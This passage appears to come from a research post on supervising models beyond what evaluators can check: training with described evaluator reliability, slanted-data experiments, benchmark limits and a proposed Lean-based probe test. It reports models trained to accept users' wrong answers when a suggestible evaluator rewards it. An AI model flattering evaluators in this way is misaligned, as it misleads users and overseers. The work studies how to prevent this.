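To show with 95% confidence that at most 10% of the labels are wrong, the group would need about 150 reports, even if every report confirmed the label. An exact calculation for that case lowers the number to 29. But if experts can't check the hard proofs, they can't supply even 29 reports.

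### Describing the quality of the feedback

Harris and colleagues try to teach a model what better feedback would look like. Each training prompt describes how reliable the evaluator is, and the prompt at deployment describes a better evaluator than any in training. The group could mark some proofs "checked by a student" and others "checked by an expert," then ask the model for a perfect referee's verdict.

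One experiment tested this on one-digit addition. The model had to decide whether a user's answer was correct. The evaluator gave it a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and $s$ for accepting one, with $s$ varying between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. At deployment, the prompt described an evaluator with $s$ = 0.

Models trained with these descriptions accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for models trained without them. Randomly shuffled descriptions gave 47.6%, so the extra text alone did not cause the improvement. But the method failed in three of nine training runs. The training data also contained good feedback, because rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it whenever $s$ was below 1.

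In a second experiment, a model was trained only on politically slanted articles, each labeled with its slant, and then asked to write unbiased ones. An automated judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% without the labels. The model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the method reversed only part of the decline.

Descriptions of evaluators could separate truth from a hurried student's opinion, because the two differ on proofs that experts can check. Separating truth from the best experts' opinion is harder. If the two agree on every training case, the model could interpret "a perfect referee" as either one, depending on what it had learned about such referees before this training.

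### Hard cases that people can still grade

Hase and colleagues needed correct answers to measure accuracy, so their hard cases were limited to questions that people could label reliably. They acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, where no amount of human effort yields reliable labels. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test questions before.

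A high score on such a benchmark doesn't show whether a model reports the truth or predicts expert opinion. If experts wrote the answer key, a model that perfectly predicts expert opinion scores 100%, and so does a model that reports the truth if the key is correct. College science questions are much harder than third-grade ones, but experts know the answers to both.

Benchmarks are better evidence of a method's failure than of its success. A method that fails on hard cases with known answers probably won't work on cases that nobody can grade. The drop from 74% to 57% is therefore a useful warning, although it doesn't show how far accuracy would fall beyond college science.

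A better test would use hard cases where people are wrong and the correct answers come from something other than their judgment. The group could take long proofs that have Lean translations, ask competent referees to judge the originals, and keep the proofs they misjudged, then test a probe trained only on short proofs. On 20 such proofs, a probe that matches the truth 80% of the time would be right on about 16, and one that matches the referees 80% of the time would be right on about 4. Checking whether a probe is right on more than half of the proofs would distinguish the two with more than 99% probability. The group would first have to check that each Lean translation follows the original argument, since a translator who repaired a gap without saying so would turn a flawed proof into a valid one.
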